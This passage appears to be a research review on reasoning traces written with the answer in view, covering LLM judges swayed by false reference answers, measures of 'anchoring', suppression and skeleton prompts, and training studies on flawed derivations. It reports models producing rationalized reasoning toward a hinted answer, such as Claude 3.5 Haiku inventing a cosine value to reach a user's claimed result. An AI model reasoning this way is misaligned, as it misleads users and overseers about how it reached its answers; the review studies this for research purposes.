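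In a further test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges the same solutions with false reference answers. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the false reference was the solution's own answer. The judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than they had with the true reference answer, and 39 points fewer than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the exact false step without a reference answer. In 98 of those cases, the same judge approved the solution when given the matching false answer.

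Yeadon and colleagues also gave the judges 50 sound solutions, each with a wrong answer presented as the correct one. The flagging rate rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the judge blamed an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. The judges were apparently finding faults to explain why the solution's answer didn't match the one they had been given.

These results matter for audits of any data set that has passed an answer filter. Every trace in it agrees with the reference answer, and that is when judges are most likely to approve bad reasoning. Yet auditors commonly give their judges the answer. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models with less flawed reasoning, includes the reference answer in its prompts both for accepting or rejecting a whole solution and for finding the first error.

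A judge can get a high overall score and still miss flawed derivations that reach correct answers. When told that the reference answer was correct, the eight judges averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.796, which is the mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on sound ones. A simple program that flagged every wrong answer and approved everything else would score 0.888 on the same physics solutions, even though it would miss all 24 flawed derivations with correct answers.

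Judges may be more dependable on full proofs, where there is no short answer to match. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a judge with a reference solution agreed with human auditors on 48 of 50 proofs about whether the proof solved the problem. But the judge was stricter about details, giving 20 of the proofs a lower mark than the auditors did and none a higher one.

Those human auditors could also see the reference solution, as could the annotators in the separate audits by Uesato and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues provided it because even doctoral students hesitated over olympiad problems without it. Yeadon and colleagues warn that access to the answer may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss during their labelling. If it had the same effect on other annotators, the baseline shares are too low.

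## Measurements of how strongly the answer steers the trace

An auditor can find a false step in a trace but can't tell whether the model would have written it without seeing the answer. Peng and colleagues tried to measure directly how much the trace depends on the answer, a dependence they call *anchoring*. Their measures don't require judging whether a step is true.

Qwen3-Max, a large model, drafted several responses to each of a set of requests that users had sent to LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max then scored its drafts and merged the best parts into one polished response. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, read each request with its finished response and wrote an answer-conditioned trace, which is reasoning that could have led from the request to the response.

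### Three measures

*Lexical anchoring* counts the response's words that turn up in the trace, in the same order. If R is the trace, A the response and LCS the length of the longest sequence of words they share, it is

LCS(R, A) / |A|

where |A| is the length of the response. Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil eggs?" and the response is "Boil the eggs for nine minutes." A trace that reads "To boil eggs until firm takes nine minutes" shares four of the response's six words, so it scores 0.67. The current version of the measure filters out words that came from the question. If the filter simply deletes "boil" and "eggs", two of the remaining four words match, and the score is 0.5. A writer could lower it further with "just under ten minutes" while relying on the response as much as before.

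*Trajectory anchoring* is about how the trace unfolds. At each point in the trace, a model that sees only the question Q and the text so far is uncertain about the next token. Entropy, H, expresses this uncertainty as a number. The measure is the average fall in entropy when the response is also visible:

average over t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

Suppose the trace has reached "Firm yolks need about", and a model that hasn't seen the response gives equal probability to "eight", "nine", "ten" and "twelve", which is 2 bits of entropy. If the model sees the response and now gives equal probability to only "nine" and "ten", the entropy falls to 1 bit. Peng and colleagues sample only five points to save computation, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the trace. If this is one of those points and the entropy doesn't fall at the other four, the trace would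 score 0.2.

*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the opposite direction and asks how far the trace gives the response away. The surprisal of a response is −log₂ of its probability, so an unlikely response has high surprisal. The measure is the share of this surprisal that reading the trace removes:

(surprisal of A given Q − surprisal of A given Q and R) / surprisal of A given Q

with results below 0 counted as 0. If a model gives the egg response a probability of 1/16 from the question alone and 1/4 after reading the trace, the surprisal falls from 4 bits to 2, and the score is 0.5.

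The last two measures can give different results. A trace may contain a lot of information about the answer because its reasoning leads to it, even though the answer had little influence on the choice of each word.

### Four zones and how they were calibrated

Peng and colleagues plot each trace on a plane, with trajectory anchoring on the horizontal axis and probabilistic anchoring on the vertical. They divide the plane into four zones and locate each zone with a text whose nature they already know. These are the reference positions when Qwen3-8B does the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 100:

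| Zone | Reference text | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | A trace written from the question alone | 0 | 0 |
| Encode | The same kind of trace with the response added at the end | 69.8 | 100 |
| Monitor | The response reduced to its function words ("the", "of", "and") | 100 | 34.5 |
| Copy | The response itself | 100 | 100 |

The function words score high on trajectory because a model given the response can predict which one comes next, but they score lower on the vertical axis because they reveal little of the content. Encode is meant for traces that give the response away but otherwise develop like normal reasoning, yet its reference text falls well over halfway along the trajectory axis.

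The scores are relative to the methods that Peng and colleagues tested. Zero is the average for blind traces, which are written without the response, and 50 is the median of the four prompting methods compared. A score of 100 is twice as far from zero as that median, and anything beyond it also counts as 100. On probabilistic anchoring, traces from the plain prompt remove 5.8% of the response's surprisal, which gives a score of 52.3. Blind traces remove about 0.3%.

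A trace falls in the Reason zone if it resembles an answer-blind trace more closely than most of its competitors do. This placement doesn't require anyone to read the trace's steps, so the zone's name suggests more than the placement shows.

### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

An obvious way to try to reduce anchoring is to tell the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning. Lin and colleagues similarly instructed their model to write as if it had never seen the answer. Peng and colleagues tested a *suppression* prompt, which tells the model three times not to output or hint at anything from the solution in its explanation. A stronger version forbids any sign that the model has "peeked" and threatens punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

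| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Trajectory, Qwen3-8B scoring | Probabilistic, Qwen3-8B scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| Skeleton (described below) | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 35.2 |

Suppression lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. The model used fewer of the response's words, yet the response apparently had more influence on what it wrote. The stronger prompt gave a trajectory score of 52.7, almost the same as the milder one.

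To explain this, Peng and colleagues borrow *ironic process theory* from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. People told not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep the answer active to avoid it. Peng and colleagues call this a hypothesis and predict that, under suppression, the model should pay more attention to the response while it writes, its internal activity should carry more information about the response, and interfering with that information should change the trace more. They leave testing these predictions to future work.

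The effect the theory is supposed to explain may not be robust either. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the middle measure was *entropic anchoring*, which described the shape of the entropy curve over a trace. Suppression appeared to raise both entropic anchoring (55.9 to 57.4) and probabilistic anchoring (37.0 to 43.6). When Peng and colleagues reran the analysis against a baseline of blind traces, neutral and suppressed traces had nearly equal entropic scores, and probabilistic anchoring was lower under suppression. They also found that the entropic score tracked trace length, and they dropped the measure. They write that the claim of an "ironic increase" in the old data "was no longer robust". The remaining evidence for the claim is trajectory anchoring, where the increase is 5.0 points with one scoring model and only 1.2 with the other.

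The second scorer, Qwen3-8B, appears to have rescored the same traces, because the lexical scores and the rates of agreement with the response's aim are identical in the two analyses. Its results may therefore not come from a separate experiment.

Less psychological explanations are also possible. The neutral prompt includes instructions to reason "from the question to your solutions" and to show "logical connections" in each step. The suppression prompt adds a prohibition but also drops both phrases. A model that is no longer told to connect its steps may well write differently, regardless of what it is monitoring.

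Part of the increase could also come from the measure itself. Trajectory anchoring compares a reader who has seen the response with one who has only the question and the trace so far. If a trace mentions the response in its first paragraph, the second reader learns it too, and the gap between the two narrows from then on. The gap stays wider for longer when a trace hides the response, so hiding it would raise trajectory anchoring even if the response influenced both traces equally. The small fall in lexical anchoring suggests that this effect is modest, but the increase it would have to explain is modest too.

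### A hinted answer inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity is a more direct way to find out whether it uses an answer it has seen. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, on multiple-choice questions where the prompt hinted at one option but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma models.

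That sounds like the monitoring Peng and colleagues have in mind, but the probes worked equally well when the model's final answer did not follow the hint. A model can represent an answer internally without that answer determining its output. To support the ironic-process explanation, a probe would have to find a stronger signal of the answer under a suppression prompt than under a neutral one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing a hint's influence on a particular step. The Anthropic researchers studied their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how a model's internal features influence one another and its output. In one prompt, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 as part of a calculation. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

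Claude 3.5 Haiku can't compute such a cosine directly. In the graph, the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, and these led to 0.8. The model wrote 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is at best a rounded value that the model never calculated.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, and each time the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number that the user claimed to have found, and the model's reasoning arrived at the new number each time. A second problem needed only the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute. On that problem, the model got the correct result whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes expressed doubt about its answer.

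The answer therefore steered the reasoning only where the model couldn't derive the step itself. With one problem of each kind, this contrast is only suggestive. But the cosine problem is the more relevant case, because STaR gives hints for exactly the problems that a model has just failed.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the example's limits. Their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. They call the cosine prompt somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs don't explain why the model attended to the hint.

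### Planning the reasoning before writing it

In Peng and colleagues' own remedy, *structural skeleton-guided reasoning*, the model still sees the response but follows a plan that it writes first. The plan has 6 to 12 numbered steps, each with one of eight tags (such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking) and a short description of what to do. The description is supposed to name the operation, not the result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph for each step.

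The tags partly limit how much a plan can reveal about the response. There are eight possible tags, so each carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the tags of an *n*-step plan carry at most 3*n* bits about the response. The plan's length adds a small amount, and the descriptions add whatever they leak. A 12-step plan could therefore convey up to 36 bits through its tags, a tiny part of the information in a long response.

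The guarantee rules out almost nothing when the answer is short. An AIME answer takes fewer than 10 bits to specify, so the tags alone could hold it three times over. The second phase is also given the response again, and the mathematics doesn't limit what passes into the trace at that point. Peng and colleagues say this, and they treat any overall reduction in anchoring as an experimental result.

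The experiments show a reduction with the skeleton prompt, which had the lowest scores in every column of the table above. The share of traces in the Reason zone was 38.0% under the neutral prompt and 54.8% under the skeleton prompt, or 37.6% and 50.6% with Qwen3-8B scoring. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of measure. With the old entropic axis, the share was 12.7% under the neutral prompt and 51.2% under the skeleton prompt.

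It is harder to tell whether the skeleton itself causes the improvement, because its prompt is several times longer than the neutral one and asks for caveats, comparisons between approaches, checks and the reasons behind important judgments. The prompt also tells the writer to avoid the response's "surface wording", which is a mild form of the suppression that the skeleton is meant to replace. The three measures don't always improve together. A stricter version, which tied each paragraph more closely to its step, lowered trajectory anchoring from 33.3 to 27.8 but raised probabilistic anchoring from 40.8 to 44.1. Another version made the model fill in typed fields for each step. Over half its paragraphs were a single sentence, and Peng and colleagues rejected it as too much like a template.

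They ran several checks on the main result:

- *Endpoint.* A judge model decided whether each trace still aimed at the same kind of response, with the same stance. Skeleton traces passed 98.9% of the time and neutral ones 99.6%. Two comparison methods that altered traces more aggressively passed 95.5% and 92.6%.
- *Length.* Longer traces tend to score slightly higher on lexical and probabilistic anchoring. Skeleton traces were about 23 tokens shorter than neutral ones, which would account for 0.15 points of the 1.22-point drop in unscaled probabilistic anchoring.
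- *Clipping.* No trace reached the upper limit of the probabilistic measure, so the limit did not create the difference. A few traces made the response less predictable than it had been from the question alone (3.7% for the skeleton, 4.9% for the neutral prompt).
- *Swapped answers.* The researchers kept the question, replaced the visible response with another and had the model write a new trace. On an index of changed wording, where higher means more change, neutral traces scored 0.812 and skeleton traces 0.799.

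The last check comes closest to an experiment on steering, and it shows the smallest benefit. Even with the skeleton, a different response produced a largely different text. The comparison also has no baseline for how much two traces written for the same response would differ.

Peng and colleagues calculated how much more predictable each token of the response had become, on average, after a given fraction of the trace. After the first tenth, the gain was about twice as large for skeleton traces as for neutral ones (0.035 bits against 0.018), but by the end it was smaller (0.111 against 0.141). Skeleton traces seem to indicate the response's direction early on but give less of its detail later.

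Peng and colleagues also had two language models judge a set of 500 traces. In one conversation they print, a user asks why teenage girls become fixated on the private lives of women footballers, then narrows the question to "shipping", which means imagining people as couples. For "self-contained derivation", the neutral trace scored 3.0 out of 5, the suppressed trace 3.5 and the skeleton trace 5.0. The neutral trace reveals that it was written from a known answer, because it includes the remark that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A student model trained on that sentence would learn to refer to a response it doesn't have.

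Marking such a trace down is reasonable, but a judge who rewards a trace for sounding as if nobody had supplied the response may be rewarding a style. The skeleton prompt explicitly instructs the writer to produce this style by supplying criteria and transitions "so the trace reads as derivation rather than quotation".

### Anchoring is not error

We can't tell from any of these measures whether a trace is a sound derivation. Probabilistic anchoring has the same weakness as the utility that Lin and colleagues assign to a trace. On the handshake problem, anchoring would be close to 1 for a proof, for the count of neighbours and for a bare assertion that the answer is 10.

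Any complete derivation has to score high, since a derivation is meant to make its conclusion certain. Lexical anchoring has the same problem with short answers, because a one-word answer scores 1 once it appears in the trace, regardless of how the trace reached it.

Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning makes its conclusion more predictable, and they treat only an excess as suspicious. They measure the excess relative to blind traces, which reduce the response's surprisal by about 0.3%. This baseline is low because an open-ended request has many acceptable responses, and a writer who hasn't seen Qwen3-Max's response will usually be working towards a different one. On the handshake problem, every blind trace that solved the problem would lead to 10, so the baseline would be near 100%. The zones were calibrated on chatbot requests and can't be applied unchanged to mathematics.

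Trajectory anchoring is better suited to measuring influence, but influence can be harmless. If a problem has two valid methods and the answer suggests which is shorter, a writer who can see the answer will be less uncertain about the first step. This lowers entropy, even though every step may still be true.

Low anchoring doesn't guarantee a sound derivation either. A trace might discuss how people greet each other at parties, mention and reject the idea of drawing a diagram, and then stop. It would reveal little about the answer, and the answer may have had little influence on it. If "10" follows, the derivation is flawed because nothing in the trace supports that number. The endpoint check would probably pass this trace, because it tests only whether the trace is aimed at the right kind of response.

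So a high score can come from a valid proof or a fudged one, and a low score can come from independent reasoning or padding. Peng and colleagues advise pairing the measures with correctness tests and human evaluation. The cosine example from Lindsey and colleagues shows why this helps. One method showed that the hint determined the intermediate value, which is anchoring, and a different method showed that the trace gave no calculation to support that value, which is a flaw.

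### Hesitation in mathematical traces

A visible solution also influences reasoning in mathematics, and the effect depends on how much of the solution the writer gets. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it solved only sometimes, and varied the material in its prompt. They counted ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "check".

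| In the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Written solution without the private thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When shown a full solution, the model wrote a seventh as much text and used far fewer uncertainty words. The shorter text explains only part of this drop, because the rate of uncertainty words also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

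The middle row is surprising because a finished solution raised accuracy by 48 points but barely changed the length or tone of the reasoning. If a short solution has so little effect on style, a bare answer like STaR's hint might have even less. An unchanged style doesn't make the reasoning sounder, though, since a long trace full of "wait" and "maybe" can still end with an answer copied from the prompt.

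### What Peng and colleagues' students learned

Peng and colleagues' practical argument against anchoring is that traces that rely on a visible response make poor training data. To test this, they had Qwen3-235B, a large model, write reasoning for 100,000 LMArena requests under each prompt, then trained smaller models on the results. For the distilled skeleton method, they first fine-tuned the large model on skeletons and traces derived from Qwen3-Max's reasoning, then had the fine-tuned model write the training set.

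The skeleton methods did best on open-ended tasks. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests scored by model judges, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after neutral training, 51.5 after suppression, 56.3 with the skeleton prompt and 59.5 with the distilled version. Suppression lowered the score on MultiChallenge, a test of 273 multi-turn conversations, from 38.2 to 35.5, and the stronger prompt lowered it to 33.0. All four student models declined on this test.

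The most striking figures come from tests outside the training material: the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training traces | AIME, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-32B | GPQA, Qwen3-8B | GPQA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Neutral | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Suppression | 35.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| Stronger suppression | 33.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 |
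| Skeleton prompt | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Distilled skeleton | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

Neutral training on answer-conditioned traces cut the smaller model's AIME score from 70.0 to 33.3, or from 21 of 30 problems to 10. The distilled skeleton method recovered about three of the 11 lost problems.

The table can't show whether letting the writer see the answer caused the collapse, because every trained model in it learned from traces written with the response in view. Separating that effect from the effect of the training itself would require a model trained on traces written for the same requests without seeing the response. Peng and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the requests, which contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems. A strong mathematical reasoner trained for four passes on 100,000 chatbot conversations could lose some of its skill regardless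 of who wrote the traces.

Length may matter as well. The traces Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote with these prompts averaged fewer than 400 tokens, whereas the model that Kim and colleagues studied used about 13,000 on a hard mathematics problem. If the training traces were similarly short, the student models were trained to stop early. Kim and colleagues trained a model on both guided and unguided solutions to mathematics problems, and only the guided ones did serious damage, but the models that wrote the guided solutions had seen a full solution with its thinking.

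Peng and colleagues compared answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces on a subset of 16,000 examples. The student trained on blind traces scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, and the one trained on neutral answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0. ArenaHard has only a few hundred requests, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

This small gap is hard to reconcile with the anchoring explanation. Blind traces are written without seeing the response, so they can't depend on it. If anchoring were what made neutral traces poor training data, removing it should help at least as much as reducing it, yet the skeleton prompt gained 5.5 points over the neutral one in the main experiment. The two comparisons used different amounts of data, and blind traces are also at a disadvantage because they don't benefit from Qwen3-Max's polished response. Still, the skeleton's advantage may come largely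 from its other features, such as explicit planning and required checks. An ablation is consistent with that. When the model wrote each part of the plan along with its reasoning, instead of finishing the plan first, the student's ArenaHard score dropped from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the neutral prompt's 50.8.

The distilled method's results are the hardest to interpret because its teacher had extra training on material from a stronger model, while the model that wrote the neutral traces did not. The plain skeleton prompt is a fairer comparison, and on AIME it gained two problems over neutral training with Qwen3-8B and none with Qwen3-32B.

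## Training experiments: what models learn from these traces

Training on flawed derivations could lower a student model's accuracy, or it could worsen the model's reasoning without changing its accuracy. Most experiments measure only accuracy. Their results conflict, partly because researchers have damaged the training traces in very different ways. Few experiments compare traces written from a known answer with traces written without one.

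### STaR with and without rationalization

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR both with rationalization and without it:

| | Without rationalization | With rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Training questions with an unaided trace | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Training questions with a hinted trace | none | 8.5% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Training problems with an unaided trace | 25.0% | 28.2% |
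| Training problems with a hinted trace | none | 0.5% |

The 3.7-point gain that Zelikman and colleagues measured on CommonsenseQA amounts to about 45 of the 1,221 questions in the development set. Only half of the extra training data came from hints. The rest came from an 8.5-point rise in the share of questions with an unaided trace. Rationalization may have caused that rise indirectly, since a better model solves more problems unaided. But the comparison can't show whether the reasoning in the hinted traces helped or whether the model just benefited from training on more questions. A better test would replace each hinted trace with the bare answer.

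The size of the gain also depended on whether the prompt included the worked examples during fine-tuning, as it did for the figures in the table. Without them, rationalization raised accuracy by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

On GSM8K, the gain of 0.6 points is about eight of 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance. The hinted traces covered fewer than 40 training problems, and the result with rationalization came after ten more rounds of training.

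Rationalization made the clearest difference in learning addition. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right before training and 32% after one round with hints. With hints, it learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

A hint is unusually helpful in addition because the answer contains most of the working. To add 48 and 37 by columns, a model writes 5, carries 1, and then writes 8 to complete 85. A model given 85 as a hint can copy both digits into place and only has to work out the carry. The derivation is sound if the carry is right. But on CommonsenseQA, the answer is a word or phrase that contains none of the reasoning behind it.

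The same paper also reports that flawed derivations harm training. Sampling at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and models trained on those samples were consistently worse than models trained on ordinary unaided traces. In the addition task, the working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that training on bad or irrelevant reasoning "prevents generalization".

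The model wrote these traces without seeing the answer, so the finding isn't about rationalization. The paper's main text gives no accuracy figures for this finding. A higher temperature makes all of a model's writing more random, so the flawed derivations may not have been the only cause of the result.

### Accuracy can rise while the working disappears

In *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024) read some of the solutions that a self-trained model produced. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator. It wrote 16 solutions to each training problem without seeing the answer, and a filter then separated correct from incorrect solutions by their final answers.

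One version of the model used supervised training on only the correct solutions, as in STaR. Another used KTO, a form of preference training that also uses the incorrect solutions, making them less probable. Both versions kept writing new solutions as they trained. On test problems from the same collection as the training problems, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 41.2% with supervised training and to 49.6% with preference training.

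Kadlčík and Štefánik then read 20 correct GSM8K solutions from each version and from the original model:

| Flaw | Before self-training | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working at all | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Part of the working missing | 5% | 100% | 15% |
| Numbers not tied to units or things in the problem | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| A step inconsistent with earlier ones | 20% | 5% | 30% |
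| Text the reader could not understand | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The samples are small, but a gap of six solutions to none, as in the first row, would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The preference-trained model still showed its working, but six of its 20 solutions contained an inconsistent step. The supervised model had only one such solution, but its solutions showed little working in which an inconsistency could appear.

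The supervised model's accuracy also fell on GSM8K itself, from 43.2% to 27.4%. Preference training raised it to 52.7%. GSM8K problems take about three steps on average, so skipping steps could well have caused the fall. In one printed example, the supervised model answers a three-step question about trees with only the number 9, when the correct answer is 8.

An answer filter doesn't stop this drift. If a solution skips a step and still gets the right answer, the filter keeps it, and training on it makes the model more likely to skip steps. STaR limits the drift by retraining from the original model in every round. Preference training similarly penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Kadlčík and Štefánik did not test which difference between their two methods preserved the working.

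The RAVR method of Lin and colleagues makes much heavier use of answer-conditioned traces. It rewards Qwen3-1.7B for writing traces that make the known answer more probable, and trains its unaided reasoning to resemble them. Lin and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters the training problems by difficulty. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics |
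|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| DAPO | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| RAVR | 44.8 | 45.0 |

RAVR beat the better of the two other methods by 1.3 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. After training on general questions, most of its lead over GRPO came from one multiple-choice test, GPQA-Diamond, where RAVR scored 40.9 and GRPO scored 35.0. Its lead on the other five benchmarks averaged about 0.4 points.

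Lin and colleagues measured the trained model's accuracy but not the soundness of its reasoning. The 50 traces that GPT-5 judged, described earlier, came from the model before this training. Lin and colleagues also counted certain words and found that the model trained with RAVR used "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the one trained with GRPO. They interpret this as less hesitation and firmer conclusions, but a model can also write "therefore" after a gap in the argument.

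Their ablations also make it less clear where the gains come from, because they still saw slight gains on mathematics after removing the term that pulls unaided reasoning towards the hinted traces. They suggest that in mathematics an answer adds little beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking.

Student models have also improved after training on traces that researchers reconstructed from published answers. The researchers scored those traces by token overlap and student accuracy, not by whether the steps were valid.

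### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Some researchers have deliberately damaged traces to see how much their content matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded each cell it examined, so a program could check every step.

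In a second training set, the traces were shuffled among the mazes, so each example had a correct path for its own maze but a trace of a search through a different one. These were extreme cases of flawed derivations, because the steps had nothing to do with the answer.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Accuracy on the same kind of maze | Accuracy on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
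| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With randomly placed walls | Matching | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on matching ones, or better, and far better than models trained without traces. The swapped traces can't have taught the model how to search the maze it was given. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help when they are consistent in form, whether or not they are correct. Another possibility is that writing a long trace gives the model more computation before it commits to a path.

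The two models had almost the same accuracy, but on mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on matching traces had a valid trace, compared with none from the model trained on swapped traces.

Training on valid traces did not guarantee valid reasoning later. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. For the model trained on matching traces from mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding model trained on mazes without loops stayed at about 98% validity.

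Harder problems can have a similar effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23. Models trained only on traces with unneeded steps also learned to include such steps. Only 40% of their traces for 15-operation problems had none, compared with 99.9% after standard training.

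Results on ordinary questions are mixed. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models on three question-answering datasets. Incorrect traces gave the best accuracy on one, correct traces on another, and training without traces on the third.

### Random errors and broken structure

A maze model trained from scratch has no earlier reasoning skill to draw on or lose. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable general model, on 4,618 answer-blind traces with correct answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with altered versions of the data and measured average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

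| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits corrupted | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0% |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

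Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters but the content of its steps has little effect. Even when they corrupted 70% of the digits, the student model kept more than half of its gain from training. Shuffling the steps without changing them removed the whole gain. After training on shuffled steps, the student opened more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

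Random digits contain no rule to learn, so a student may ignore them and learn the surrounding pattern. But an answer filter can let through a wrong method that the student can learn, such as counting only the handshakes with two neighbours. We can therefore infer little about a student's tolerance of a repeated bad method from its tolerance of random errors.

Li and colleagues also did not try to preserve correct answers when they altered the digits. The closest test of flawed derivations with correct answers is in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026). They used rules to insert six kinds of error, which they had seen in a model's own wrong solutions, into the worked solutions in GSM8K, and trained OLMo-2-1B on the results.

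In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The original solution calculates 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. A corrupted version starts with 8, which is not in the problem, and gets 16 and then 24. Misra and colleagues used such traces in two conditions, one keeping the false final answer (24 here) and the other restoring the correct one (18). A third condition paired correct steps with a false answer. The second condition resembles a hinted trace in which the writer ignores the working and copies the known answer.

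As the share of corrupted traces rose, average accuracy across all conditions fell from 43.6% with the original traces to 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. Of the three combinations, false steps with correct answers reduced accuracy the least, and correct steps with false answers reduced it the most. An accuracy test would naturally favour training data with correct answers, whatever steps come before them.

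Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. Invented numbers, which are drawn at random, did less harm than the other five error types, which include using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. This gives some support to the idea that noise harms a student model less than a wrong method does, although random calculation errors did not show the same pattern.

Misra and colleagues then trained every model with GRPO on uncorrupted problems, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy recovered to about 60% on average, and the worst case was 1.8 points below the 60.7% reached after training on the original solutions. Training first on eight three-line traces with false sums led to higher accuracy, 69.3%, while GRPO alone reached 35.0%. Some of that gap probably reflects learning to format answers, because the evaluation accepted only one exact format.

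They suggest that checking every step of such training data may be less necessary than checking answers during reinforcement learning. Their evidence supports this for accuracy, in one small model on grade-school problems. They did not measure whether the recovered models' steps were valid, so the evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning "unlearns" the flawed reasoning, as they claim in their title. For one of the two maze models trained on matching traces, GRPO raised accuracy while valid traces became rarer.

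### Squaring these results with STaR's temperature finding

Swapped traces can help a maze model, yet bad reasoning stopped GPT-J from learning addition. One reason may be that STaR trains the model on traces it wrote itself. If a round of training makes its reasoning worse, the model writes worse traces for the next round and also solves fewer problems, which leaves it less to learn from. The studies by Valmeekam and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used fixed sets of traces, so the damage could not build up this way.

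A mixture of good and bad traces may be harder to learn from than traces that are all irrelevant in the same way. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped increasing shares of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share approached 100%. High-temperature sampling also produces a mixture, since only some of the correct answers have sound working.

Models did worse without traces on both mazes and addition. The maze model solved only 10% of loop-free mazes without them. In STaR's addition task, a model trained without any working reached 76.3%, against 89.5% for STaR.

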